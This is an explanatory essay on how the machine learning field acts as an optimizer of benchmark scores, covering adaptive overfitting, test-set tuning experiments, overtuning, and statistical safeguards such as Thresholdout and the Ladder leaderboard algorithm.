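# The machine learning field as an optimizer of benchmark scores

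## In what sense is the machine learning field an optimizer?

Machine learning is the practice of building programs whose behaviour comes from data rather than from hand-written rules. An algorithm starts with a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and changes those numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. The builder wants to know how well the model will do on examples outside that set. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* define the generalization error as the expected loss on a random future example, where loss is a number that grows with the model's mistakes. No one can compute this error directly, so builders estimate it from a sample of examples they kept out of training.

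Textbook practice divides the data into three parts. The builder fits the parameters on the training set, uses the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and uses the test set only for the final measurement. The validation set is needed because the builder always has choices to make, such as the values of the hyperparameters, which are training settings like the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters). *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that running one algorithm with different hyperparameters produces different models, which someone then has to rank.

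A benchmark turns the final measurement into a public contest. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which a research community adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. Researchers call the best-scoring model the state of the art. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adds to the definition a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. It also repeats what Moritz Hardt calls the iron rule of the field, which is to use whatever works, as judged by benchmark results.

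### The loop around training

Inside a single training run, the optimizer is usually gradient descent. It computes which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, moves all the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeats. This inner loop runs inside a second search, the outer loop. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) used that term for the search for good hyperparameters, but it also fits the field's wider practice. A researcher proposes a candidate, such as a new architecture (the arrangement of a model's computations) or a different mix of data, trains it with the inner loop, and scores it on a benchmark. If the score beats earlier ones, a paper or a product follows; if not, the candidate usually disappears. Other groups copy the successful candidates and make their own changes to them.

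*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay et al., 2021) similarly describes model development as a complex optimization in which researchers explore a "fitness surface" and benchmarks strongly affect both the starting point and the fitness function. This process resembles gradient descent in some ways but differs from it in important others.

Gradient descent searches a space with a fixed number of dimensions, one per parameter, while the outer loop searches over anything that a researcher can write as code and afford to train. The outer loop also has no gradient. Gradient descent computes a correction for every parameter at each step, but a benchmark returns only one score per candidate, so the researcher has to guess what to try next. The objectives also differ, since gradient descent lowers the loss on the training set and the outer loop raises a score on data that gradient descent is never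 supposed to use.

Gradient descent needs little memory beyond the current parameters, while the outer loop's memory lies in papers, shared code, recommended settings and released models. Dehghani and colleagues call benchmarks "stateful" for this reason. Most follow-ups to the Vision Transformer, an image model, started from its released parameters, and entrants to GLUE, a suite of language tasks, built up a set of preparation steps known as the "standard GLUE tricks". Gradient descent also keeps correcting a single model, whereas the outer loop compares rivals, keeps a few and drops the rest, which makes it closer to animal breeding.

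An old joke in the field calls this "graduate student descent". Wiktionary attributes the phrase to the researcher David McAllester and gives citations from 2011 onwards. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. Students measure a baseline or an earlier state of the art, then modify it by trial and error without a sound hypothesis. When a change helps slightly, they continue in that direction until they reach a local optimum, "often a publishable result", and then supply an explanation. The phrase correctly suggests a local, incremental search, but "hill climbing" describes it better because no one has a gradient to follow.

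### From speech recognition to ImageNet

Benchmarks began as a way to choose computers. Raji and colleagues mention a series of reports from 1962 that measured machines on prototype tasks so that buyers didn't have to weigh every feature of every vendor's product. Machine learning adopted a version that came out of speech and language research in the 1980s, chiefly through Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. Their common task framework had a public training set, a group of enrolled competitors, and a referee who scored the prediction rules the competitors submitted.

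This sped up the outer loop a great deal. Researchers had been updating their results about twice a year, and now they could evaluate an experiment every hour. *More than Marketing?* (2024) relays the linguist Kenneth Church's point that frequent evaluation made hill climbing possible. Funding then reinforced the habit. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered an early period of "patient money" from DARPA, with no required deliverables, in a community small enough for everyone to know everyone. Later DARPA made metrics a key condition of funding, a change that one participant attributed to Anthony Tether, its director from 2001.

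DARPA's speech programme led to the TIMIT speech benchmark, and computer vision later adopted benchmarks too. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the ImageNet challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used roughly one million images in 1,000 object classes and became the showcase for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. By then the referee who oversaw evaluations had a much smaller role. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statistical principles required keeping test sets locked away, but practitioners put them on the internet for anyone to use. The essay also describes how model builders tried architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and scaled the promising ones up to ImageNet. More than 15,000 papers report CIFAR-10 results, and nobody knows how many unpublished evaluations were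 run for each paper.

### Does the word fit?

In AI safety, "optimizer" has a strict sense. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines it as a system that internally searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap doesn't qualify because, although it keeps water in the bottle, its designer did the searching. People in the machine learning field do compare candidates against a written score, but it is less clear whether the field as a whole is a single searching system.

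The machine learning field can select for high benchmark scores without anyone directing it. Dehghani and colleagues point out that there are no hard rules on which benchmarks count, and that the pressure comes from reviewers who ask why a method lacks results on some familiar dataset. Hubinger and colleagues treat biological evolution, which also has no director, as an optimizer that selects for genetic fitness, though they warn that the analogy does not hold up under intense scrutiny. In one respect the field fits the strict definition of an optimizer better than evolution does, because its participants read its objective on a public leaderboard.

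A more damaging objection is that the participants want different things. Companies want revenue, students want careers, and some researchers want to understand why a method works. Even the score depends partly on which tasks are chosen. Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE. Six different models came first across the 70 sets. So there is no single quantity that everyone maximizes, but a high score often serves their different aims. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson, who argue that when high-status publication depends on state-of-the-art accuracy, the safest choice is "incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". The strength of that pressure will vary between benchmarks.

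The field also changes its target. Once models match human scores on a task, most researchers lose interest and someone builds a harder version, as happened with SQuAD, a reading test that gained a second edition. A pure maximizer of a fixed number would never switch to a new test. *The ground of optimization* offers a looser definition that fits the field better, under which an optimizing system tends to move from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances. The field behaves roughly like this while a benchmark is in active use, with the best score rising even as laboratories join and leave and methods fall out of fashion. Over decades it looks more like a series of searches, each of which inherits methods from the last and starts on a test that no one has yet used to select methods.

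So we can defend the claim that the field optimizes by selection. On that basis, we should expect methods that suit the current tests to spread and the best published scores to tend to be too high, but we have no reason to expect the field to plan ahead or defend its objective. The objections to calling the field an optimizer are weaker where people give AI agents a written goal and let them run the outer loop. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reproduces instructions for an agent to "hill-climb the metrics" for up to twelve hours. *Agora* (2026) records many agents building on each other's work. Most of the follow-on effort went to a single lineage, while side branches soon died out.

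### The best of N equal models

The best benchmark scores should tend to be higher than the models' true accuracy. Suppose a laboratory trains N equally accurate models and measures each on a test set. Each score equals the true accuracy plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Any one score is right on average, but the highest is too high on average because selecting it also selects the most favorable error.

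For normally distributed errors the expected excess is at most σ√(2 ln N). To see this, let M be the largest of the N errors and t any positive number. Then exp(t·E[M]) is at most E[exp(tM)], which is at most the sum of the N separate expectations, N·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ. For independent errors the bound is close to the true value when N is very large, but too high when N is small. At N = 27, for example, the bound is 2.6σ, while the actual expectation is about 2.0σ.

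If 27 models each have a true accuracy of 80%, their scores on a test of 1,600 questions will have a standard deviation of σ = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,600), or one percentage point. The best of them will score about 82%, but on new questions of the same kind it will score about 80%. The best score's excess over true accuracy grows slowly with the number of models, reaching about 2.5σ for 100 models and 3.2σ for 1,000.

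In real searches, the effect can be smaller or larger than in this example. Models that take the same test share some of their luck, which makes the effect smaller. They also differ in ability, so selection finds real gains too. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of three points and measurement errors have one of one point, and both are normal and independent, then on average only a tenth of the winner's lead over the mean is luck. The effect can be larger because the example fixes all the candidates in advance, while researchers in the outer loop design the next candidate after seeing earlier scores. This lets them drift, knowingly or not, towards the quirks of one test set.

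### Four ways to a higher score

Selection on noise is a mild case of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, noticed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when policymakers try to steer by it, and that Marilyn Strathern later broadened this into the version most people now cite, that a measure no longer measures well once people aim at it. For benchmarks, this means that a score tracks ability less well once people work to raise it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant, who divide such failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones. The best-of-N example is regressional. In a causal failure, someone raises the score in a way that doesn't improve the ability.

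Strathern's wording is too sweeping as a prediction, though. In the example above, the published number is wrong, but the laboratory loses nothing by choosing the luckiest model because all 27 are equally good. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses what happens as selection on an imperfect measure grows very strong. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, selection stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection first becomes useless and then harmful.

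A benchmark score can rise without a matching gain in ability for four reasons, and each needs its own check. One is adaptive overfitting, which occurs when people choose models using earlier results on the same test set. This can happen even if no test question enters the training data, because the information passes through the builders' decisions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore distinguishes it from direct contamination. The natural check is a new test set, built to match the old one, that could not have been used to select any earlier model. Even then, a lower score may reflect distribution shift rather than overfitting. In that case, the new questions differ in kind from the old ones and may be harder.

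Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. It inflates scores through the inner loop, and one training run is enough. The risk grew when companies began to train language models on text from the open web, since outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. New questions expose contamination as well as adaptive overfitting, provided they were absent from the training data, so a drop in scores on new questions cannot by itself distinguish the two.

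Selective reporting means publishing the best of several results and withholding the rest. The best-of-N arithmetic applies, except that the reader does not know N. Researchers can also select which tasks or settings to report. Dehghani and colleagues found that papers on Atari game-playing used 49 games in one case and 57 in others, and that one paper gave its best run without any measure of spread. A full record of attempts would show how much selection took place, but Gencoglu and colleagues argue that authors and journals avoid negative results. A laboratory that tries 27 variants on a public test and reports only the winner is doing both selective reporting and adaptive overfitting.

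Poor construct validity is a different problem, because the score may be honestly obtained and repeatable. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. SNLI, a language benchmark, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that a model could often infer the answer from just one of the two sentences, because of habits in how people wrote the examples. A model that had learned those habits would do just as well on a fresh test set by the same writers. To expose the problem, researchers would have to write the sentences differently or test the model on another task that requires the same ability.

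## What do researchers tune, and how much does tuning on the test set inflate scores?

Researchers choose a model's architecture, its hyperparameters and the mixture of data it trains on. Less visibly, they can also choose the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. They can also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and keep whichever scored best. A better architecture may help on many kinds of data, but much of a lucky seed's advantage is likely to vanish on new questions. David Picard tried up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that scores varied little on average but that unusually good seeds were easy to find, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026).

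### Automated architecture search

Zoph and Le (2016) automated part of this search in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small neural network, the controller, to describe other networks one setting at a time. For an image model, the settings included the size and number of filters in each layer. Their system built each network, trained it briefly, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images held out from CIFAR-10's training set. It then adjusted the controller so that it was more likely to repeat the choices that produced high-scoring networks.

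Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 network architectures, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). They then tuned the hyperparameters of the best one and scored it once on the test set. With wider layers, it misclassified 3.65% of the images, against 3.74% for a comparable human-designed network. The difference is nine images in a test set of 10,000, and another human-designed network had already reached 3.46%.

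They had a clearer win on Penn Treebank, a small text dataset for testing language models. The usual score is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that come next. The controller tried 15,000 of roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ possible designs, and the best reached a perplexity of 62.4, against the previous record of 66.0. A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), credits this work with starting the modern wave of research on the method.

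Zoph and Le reported that their controller beat random search. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search more thoroughly. They drew architectures at random, trained each one briefly, and gave only the best quarter of each round four times as much training. In two GPU-days this method tried more than 300 architectures on Penn Treebank and reached a perplexity of 56.4 (lower is better), close to the 56.3 published for ENAS, a leading search method. On CIFAR-10 its error rate was 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS, another search method, did slightly better on Penn Treebank, at 55.7. Earlier papers had made random search look much weaker by allowing it only 1, 8 or 24 architectures. Li and Talwalkar drew their candidates from a space of building blocks that other researchers had designed, so those researchers probably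 deserve some of the credit.

They also tried a version of random search that needs less compute because all candidates share one set of parameters. It reached 55.5, the best result for any architecture search on that benchmark, but when they repeated the whole procedure with different seeds, they got a worse score of 56.5. That one-point difference is larger than the gap between most of the methods they compared. Of 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at major conferences since 2018, none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly, and most reported only the best architecture found.

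### When the baseline gets less tuning

A new method can also look better than an old one because its inventors spent more effort tuning it. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested this with the LSTM, a 1997 design that newer architectures appeared to have overtaken. They compared it with the recurrent highway network, which had a published perplexity of 65.4 on Penn Treebank, and with the cell found by Zoph and Le's controller. They gave all three similar safeguards against overfitting and used the same automatic tuner, which needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. When each model had 24 million parameters, the LSTM had the best perplexity, 58.3, compared with 59.7 for the searched cell and 62.2 for the highway network.

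Retuning helped the LSTM far more than the highway network. Melis and colleagues thought this was probably because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, though they could not rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs. They called such tuning nearly unavoidable when someone develops a new model. They also retrained their best models with new seeds and concluded that a difference of 1.0 in perplexity was statistically robust. The models the tuner chose beat the average rerun by only about one standard deviation, so the many tuning trials had fitted little noise.

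The controller had selected the searched cell on Penn Treebank. With one layer and 24 million parameters, the cell was only 0.2 behind the LSTM on that dataset but 3.9 behind on Wikitext-2. Melis and colleagues suggested that the cell might have overfitted to Penn Treebank, but they wanted results for deeper versions before drawing that conclusion.

Unequal tuning is hard to classify as adaptive overfitting or contamination, because the new model's score may be accurate. To find the problem, someone has to tune the baseline properly. A fresh test set would not reveal it, because the poorly tuned baseline would do badly there too.

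Both architecture studies are old, but the problem has persisted. Most language-model builders use AdamW, a rule for turning gradients into parameter updates, and many papers have claimed that some alternative trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) carefully tuned ten such rules at four model sizes. The strongest group trained models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that a fair AdamW baseline should tune and asks for comparable tuning budgets on both sides. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, goes further by preventing tuning to each task. In one track, described in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), each entry must use one fixed set of hyperparameters on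 nine different workloads.

### Tuning on the data that researchers report

Zoph and Le kept their test set out of the search, as textbooks require. Much of the field does not, partly because benchmark organizers often withhold the official test answers. Researchers therefore report results on ImageNet's validation split and GLUE's development split (another name for a validation set), which they also use for tuning.

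Fregonara and colleagues document how routine this is. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a machine learning library, measures accuracy on the validation split after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. The code for three well-known image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, even labels that split "test". For the smaller GLUE tasks, the developers of the language model BERT ran training several times from different random starts and kept the model that did best on the development split. The developers of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, used the development split both to choose a checkpoint and to report its score.

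Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure the inflation this causes. They used two small classification datasets, MNIST-1D (short one-dimensional signals) and CIFAR-10, and three GLUE tasks, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). They tested eight architectures on each benchmark, with 30 runs per architecture. In each run, they drew new training, validation and test sets, sampled 30 random configurations, including the seed, and trained a model with each.

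They then applied two selection rules to the same 30 models. One picked the configuration λ_val with the highest validation accuracy, and the other picked λ_test, with the highest test accuracy. If A(λ, D) is the accuracy of configuration λ on data D, the adaptive overfitting gap is

Δ = A(λ_test, D_test) − A(λ_val, D_test).

So Δ is the extra test accuracy a researcher can report by choosing on the test set. It cannot be negative, because λ_test is by definition the best of the 30 on that set. The table gives the range of results across the eight architectures, in percentage points except where marked.

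| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Runs with zero gap | Mean gap | Run-to-run standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 48.3% | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 41.2% | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 |
| RTE | about 509 | 25.8% | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 20.0% | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 |
| MRPC | about 750 | 12.9% | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 |

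In 98.3% of the zero-gap runs on CIFAR-10 and 90.3% of those on MRPC, both rules picked the same configuration. In the rest, they picked different configurations that tied. A configuration that is clearly better than the others tends to score highest on both sets, in which case looking at the test set gains nothing.

The gap is also smaller than the best-of-N calculation suggests. Picking the best of thirty equally good models with independent errors would produce a gap of just under half a point on CIFAR-10 test sets of this size, roughly four times what Fregonara and colleagues observed. When they rescored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 newly collected images, the test-tuned models averaged 86.12% and the validation-tuned ones 86.16%. So the test-tuned models' small advantage on the original test sets did not carry over to new data, as we'd expect if it came from luck.

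Fregonara and colleagues report a statistically significant effect for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, but this is weak evidence. Their measure counts a positive gap as a win and a zero gap as half a win, so it cannot fall below the 50% that they treat as no effect. The size of the gap is more informative. In 35 of the 40 combinations, the mean gap was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and the largest was 1.25 times the standard deviation, for a small language model on RTE.

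That comparison slightly understates the problem. Noise between runs can raise or lower a score and averages out over repeated runs, while test-tuning always raises it. The standard deviation also includes the effect of drawing new data for each run, whereas competitors on a public benchmark all use the same test set. Record-setting margins can also be tiny. Zoph and Le's 0.09-point lead on CIFAR-10 is about as large as the gain from test-tuning in this experiment.

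Rankings barely changed when every model got the same treatment. On CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE, the eight architectures ranked in the same order under both rules. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places on each dataset, but their scores were too close to tell apart. The top model never changed.

But this depends on everyone tuning in the same way. In the accuracies that Fregonara and colleagues publish, the second-placed architecture's test-tuned score is higher than the leader's validation-tuned score on three of the five benchmarks. On MRPC, for example, RoBERTa's test-tuned 87.13% beats DeBERTa's validation-tuned 86.23%, although DeBERTa leads whenever both are tuned the same way. Fregonara and colleagues do warn that mixed comparisons favour the test-tuned model. They want researchers to report test-tuning openly, which would help readers see which comparisons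 are unfair. They also suggest that the field should treat the practice as normal, which seems riskier because nobody can ensure that all competitors do it equally.

The experiment has other limits. Thirty configurations is a small search, although one architecture on MNIST-1D gave much the same result with 100 configurations and larger data sets. The largest model had about 142 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Random search also chooses candidates without using earlier scores, unlike most researchers in the outer loop. Each gap comes from a single search, whereas thousands of groups may reuse a public test set for years.

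### When tuning selects a worse model

Selecting on noisy results can inflate the reported score, and it can also make a search discard a good configuration for a worse one that scored better by chance. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this second problem overtuning. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the true error of the current incumbent minus the lowest true error among all incumbents up to that point. If it is zero, the validation scores may still be too optimistic, but no earlier incumbent was better than the current one.

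To compare tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide this loss by the largest improvement any favourite achieved over the starting configuration. A value of 0.1 means that the search lost a tenth of its possible gain. A value above 1, which they call severe, means that the final choice is worse than the starting configuration.

They computed this for tuning runs from seven earlier studies, using separate test data to estimate the true errors. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning and 70% had a value below 0.1, but about 10% were severe. These figures exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved test performance, because dividing by a gain near zero gives meaningless values. Overtuning varied widely between studies. One had almost none, while in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15% were severe.

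The amount of data explains part of the difference. In the study that Schneider and colleagues examined most closely, the odds of overtuning were roughly half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Repeated cross-validation, which rotates the held-out portion through the data several times and averages the scores, also made overtuning rarer and milder. Longer searches made it more likely, though the effect levelled off.

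Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two methods that use earlier scores to choose the next configuration. These adaptive methods were slightly more likely to overtune, but when they did, the loss was smaller. The methods searched on validation data, so the comparison doesn't measure how much an adaptive search would inflate a score if it searched on the test set.

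## Why should reusing a test set mislead, according to theory?

Statisticians can make strong guarantees about test scores when researchers choose every model in advance, as in the random search by Fregonara and colleagues, but only very weak ones when each choice depends on earlier scores.

### Models fixed in advance

Suppose someone chooses k models before seeing any test results and scores them all on the same n examples. Take one model with true accuracy p. On each example its result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, differs from p by an error X with mean zero. Wassily Hoeffding proved that for such errors E[exp(sX)] is at most exp(s²/8) for any positive s. The examples are independent, so the same expectation for the sum of all n errors is at most exp(s²n/8). If the measured accuracy is more than ε above p, that sum is greater than nε, which has a probability of at most exp(s²n/8 − snε).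 This is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2ε²n). Errors in the other direction obey the same limit, so

P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n).

The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. This rule, the union bound, gives 2k exp(−2ε²n) for the chance that any of the k models is off by more than ε. Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives

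ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

For 10,000 models on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation split, with δ = 0.05, ε is about 1.1 percentage points. So there is a 95% chance that all 10,000 scores, including the highest, are within 1.1 points of their true values. The margin would be 0.6 points for a single model and 1.3 points for a million.

Even this is pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every possible accuracy. At a margin of one percentage point, the formula allows only about 550 models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) used exact probabilities for models that are 75.6% accurate and got a limit of 257,397 models.

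The first step of the argument, that the errors have mean zero, holds only if the researcher chose the model without using the test examples. If the model depends on earlier scores from those examples, adaptive overfitting can push the mean above zero.

The union bound still holds, but it now has to cover every model the researcher might have built under different scores. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so a researcher who follows a fixed procedure could reach any of (n + 1)^(k−1) models by the k-th submission, as Mania and colleagues point out. Replacing k with that number in the formula gives a margin on 50,000 images of 10 points after 100 submissions and over 100 points after 10,000, at which point the bound guarantees nothing.

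### A majority vote of random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack showing that reusing a test set can mislead, which an empty guarantee alone doesn't prove. The test has n yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so every method has a true accuracy of 50%. A contestant submits k random answer sheets and sees their scores. The contestant then reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below half, so that it scores above half. The final submission gives the majority answer to each question across the sheets.

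Suppose n = 10,000 and k = 1,000. The score of a random sheet has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or half a point. Its average distance from 50% is √(2/π) times that, or about 0.4 points, so after the reversals the average sheet is right on 50.4% of the questions. On any one question, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. That average is a quarter of a standard deviation above a tie, so by the normal approximation the majority is correct about 60% of the time. The final sheet therefore scores about 60% on this test, but it would score 50% on new questions.

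Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which leaves about 500 sheets to vote and, by the same arithmetic, a score of about 57%. When k is much smaller than n, reversing the low-scoring sheets gives a gain of roughly √(k/n)/π. This gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the margin for fixed models grows only with the square root of a logarithm.

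Picking the best of the 1,000 random sheets would give only about 51.6%. The first 1,000 sheets stay within the bound for fixed models, which is 2.3 points here. Only the last sheet depends on the scores, and only it exceeds the bound, so a single adaptive step is enough to exceed it. The contestant never sees a test answer. Rounding the scores doesn't help much unless it is coarser than about 1/√n, which is one point here. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, rounded to five decimal places at the time.

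An analyst can make the same mistake without trying to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, which are kept out of training. Each example had 10,000 random features and a coin-flip label. The analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that also did so in the holdout set, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, though no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new examples. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the holdout set both to choose the features and to score the classifier.

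### Limiting what each answer reveals

Adaptive data analysis is the study of how to draw valid conclusions when each question asked of a dataset may depend on earlier answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) started the field in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, where they studied how many statistical queries can be answered from a dataset. A statistical query is a function that gives each example a number between 0 and 1, and an answer is correct if it is within some tolerance of the function's average over the whole population. A model's accuracy is one such average, with 1 for each example the model gets right and 0 for each it gets wrong.

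The table shows how the number of test examples has to grow with the number of queries, m, if the tolerance stays fixed.

| How the researcher chooses queries | What the organiser returns | Test examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All in advance | The average on the test set | Proportional to log m |
| Adaptively | The average on the test set | Proportional to m |
| Adaptively | That average plus independent random noise | Roughly proportional to √m |
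| Adaptively | Coordinated noisy answers, at a computing cost that grows exponentially with the number of features | Roughly log m times the number of yes-or-no features |

The coin-flip test shows why noise helps. The attacker relies on differences of about half a point between random sheets. If the organiser adds noise with a standard deviation of one point to every score, the attacker will often reverse the wrong sheets, and the gain falls from 10 points to about 4.5. When the noise is much larger than the differences between sheets, the gain grows with √k/n instead of √(k/n). The attacker then needs on the order of n² submissions to do the damage that n submissions did before. (These figures are arithmetic too.)

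To prove that noise works against every strategy, Dwork and colleagues used differential privacy, a standard first developed for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members. Let A be a randomised algorithm that reads a dataset, and let S and S′ be any two datasets that differ in one example. Then A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible outputs,

P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ exp(ε) · P(A(S′) ∈ O) + δ.

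Here ε and δ measure privacy rather than error. If ε is 0.01 and δ is zero, replacing one example changes the probability of any output by at most about 1%.

Together, the organiser and the researcher can be treated as one algorithm that reads the test set and outputs the researcher's final model. If one test example were swapped for another from the same population, the algorithm would still output each possible model with nearly the same probability. So the final model can't do much better on that example, on average, than on one outside the test set. This holds for every test example, so the expected gap between test accuracy and true accuracy is at most exp(ε) − 1 + δ, which is about one point with the values above.

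This works even if nobody knows how the researcher thinks, because anything the researcher derives from a private answer is just as private. A sequence of private steps is also private, though with a larger ε. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that these two properties let designers build complicated interactive algorithms from simple private parts.

This guarantee requires a large test set. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version that holds with high probability rather than on average. Their simplest theorem guarantees a gap of at most two points with 95% confidence when the test set has about 131,000 examples and ε is at most 0.01 for the whole interaction.

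### The reusable holdout

Adding noise to every answer is wasteful if most queries cause no overfitting. In their 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which checks every query against the holdout set but reveals a number from that set only when it detects overfitting.

1. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The algorithm adds noise of scale 2σ to T to get a working threshold.
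2. The researcher submits a query, such as the accuracy of a new model, and the algorithm computes its average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. The algorithm adds fresh noise of scale 4σ to the working threshold and checks whether the two averages differ by more than the result.
4. If they don't, it returns the training average.
5. If they do, it returns the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, takes one off the budget and draws new noise for the working threshold.
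6. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

All the noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. In step 4 the researcher receives a number they could have computed alone, and learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees with it. These answers reveal so little about the holdout set that the number of queries can grow exponentially with its size. The holdout set must be larger the more times the training average misleads, and its required size grows roughly with the square root of B.

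A neural network that has memorised its training data would trigger step 5 on nearly every query. But the theorem holds for any other first guess, so an organiser could replace the training average with a score on a separate validation set.

The constants are a bigger obstacle. For 1,000 queries, a budget of 10 and answers within four points at 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 108 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these values for direct use. Their simulation used much less noise than the proof requires, with a threshold of 0.04 and the same 10,000 holdout examples as before. The algorithm still prevented the overfitting on coin-flip labels. When they made 20 of the features slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

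### A limit on any practical method

No practical algorithm can accurately answer an unlimited number of adaptive queries. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method with n examples can accurately answer more than about n³ such queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to the order of n², which nearly matches what an organiser can achieve by adding independent noise. Both results assume, as does much of cryptography, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

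The proofs describe an analyst who works out which examples the organiser holds. The method comes from a technique for catching film pirates, in which a distributor gives each customer a copy with different hidden marks. Even if several customers mix their copies, the distributor can trace at least one of them from the result. In the proofs, the test examples correspond to the customers and the organiser's answers correspond to the pirated film. The analyst traces one example, leaves it out of later queries and repeats the process until almost none are left. The analyst can then easily find a query on which the organiser's answer is badly wrong. Encryption stops the organiser from using the queries to learn about the rest of the population.

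These results hold only for data with many features. With few features, a large enough sample resembles the whole population, so its averages are accurate for every query. The results also assume that the analyst knows the population's distribution in advance, which a real researcher does not.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoid this limit by requiring a leaderboard to be accurate only about the best score so far, rather than about every submission. Their algorithm, the Ladder, tracks the lowest error rate published so far, R, which starts at infinity, and uses a step size η. For each submission, the Ladder computes the error rate on the test set. If this is below R − η, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new R. Otherwise it publishes the old R again, so the contestant learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement.

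An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times. A list of the submissions that set a new best score, with the values published for them, therefore captures everything a contestant has learned. After k submissions, this list takes at most about (1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η) bits. The contestant could have reached at most about (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) different models, and k is now in the base instead of the exponent. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then apply to this smaller set.

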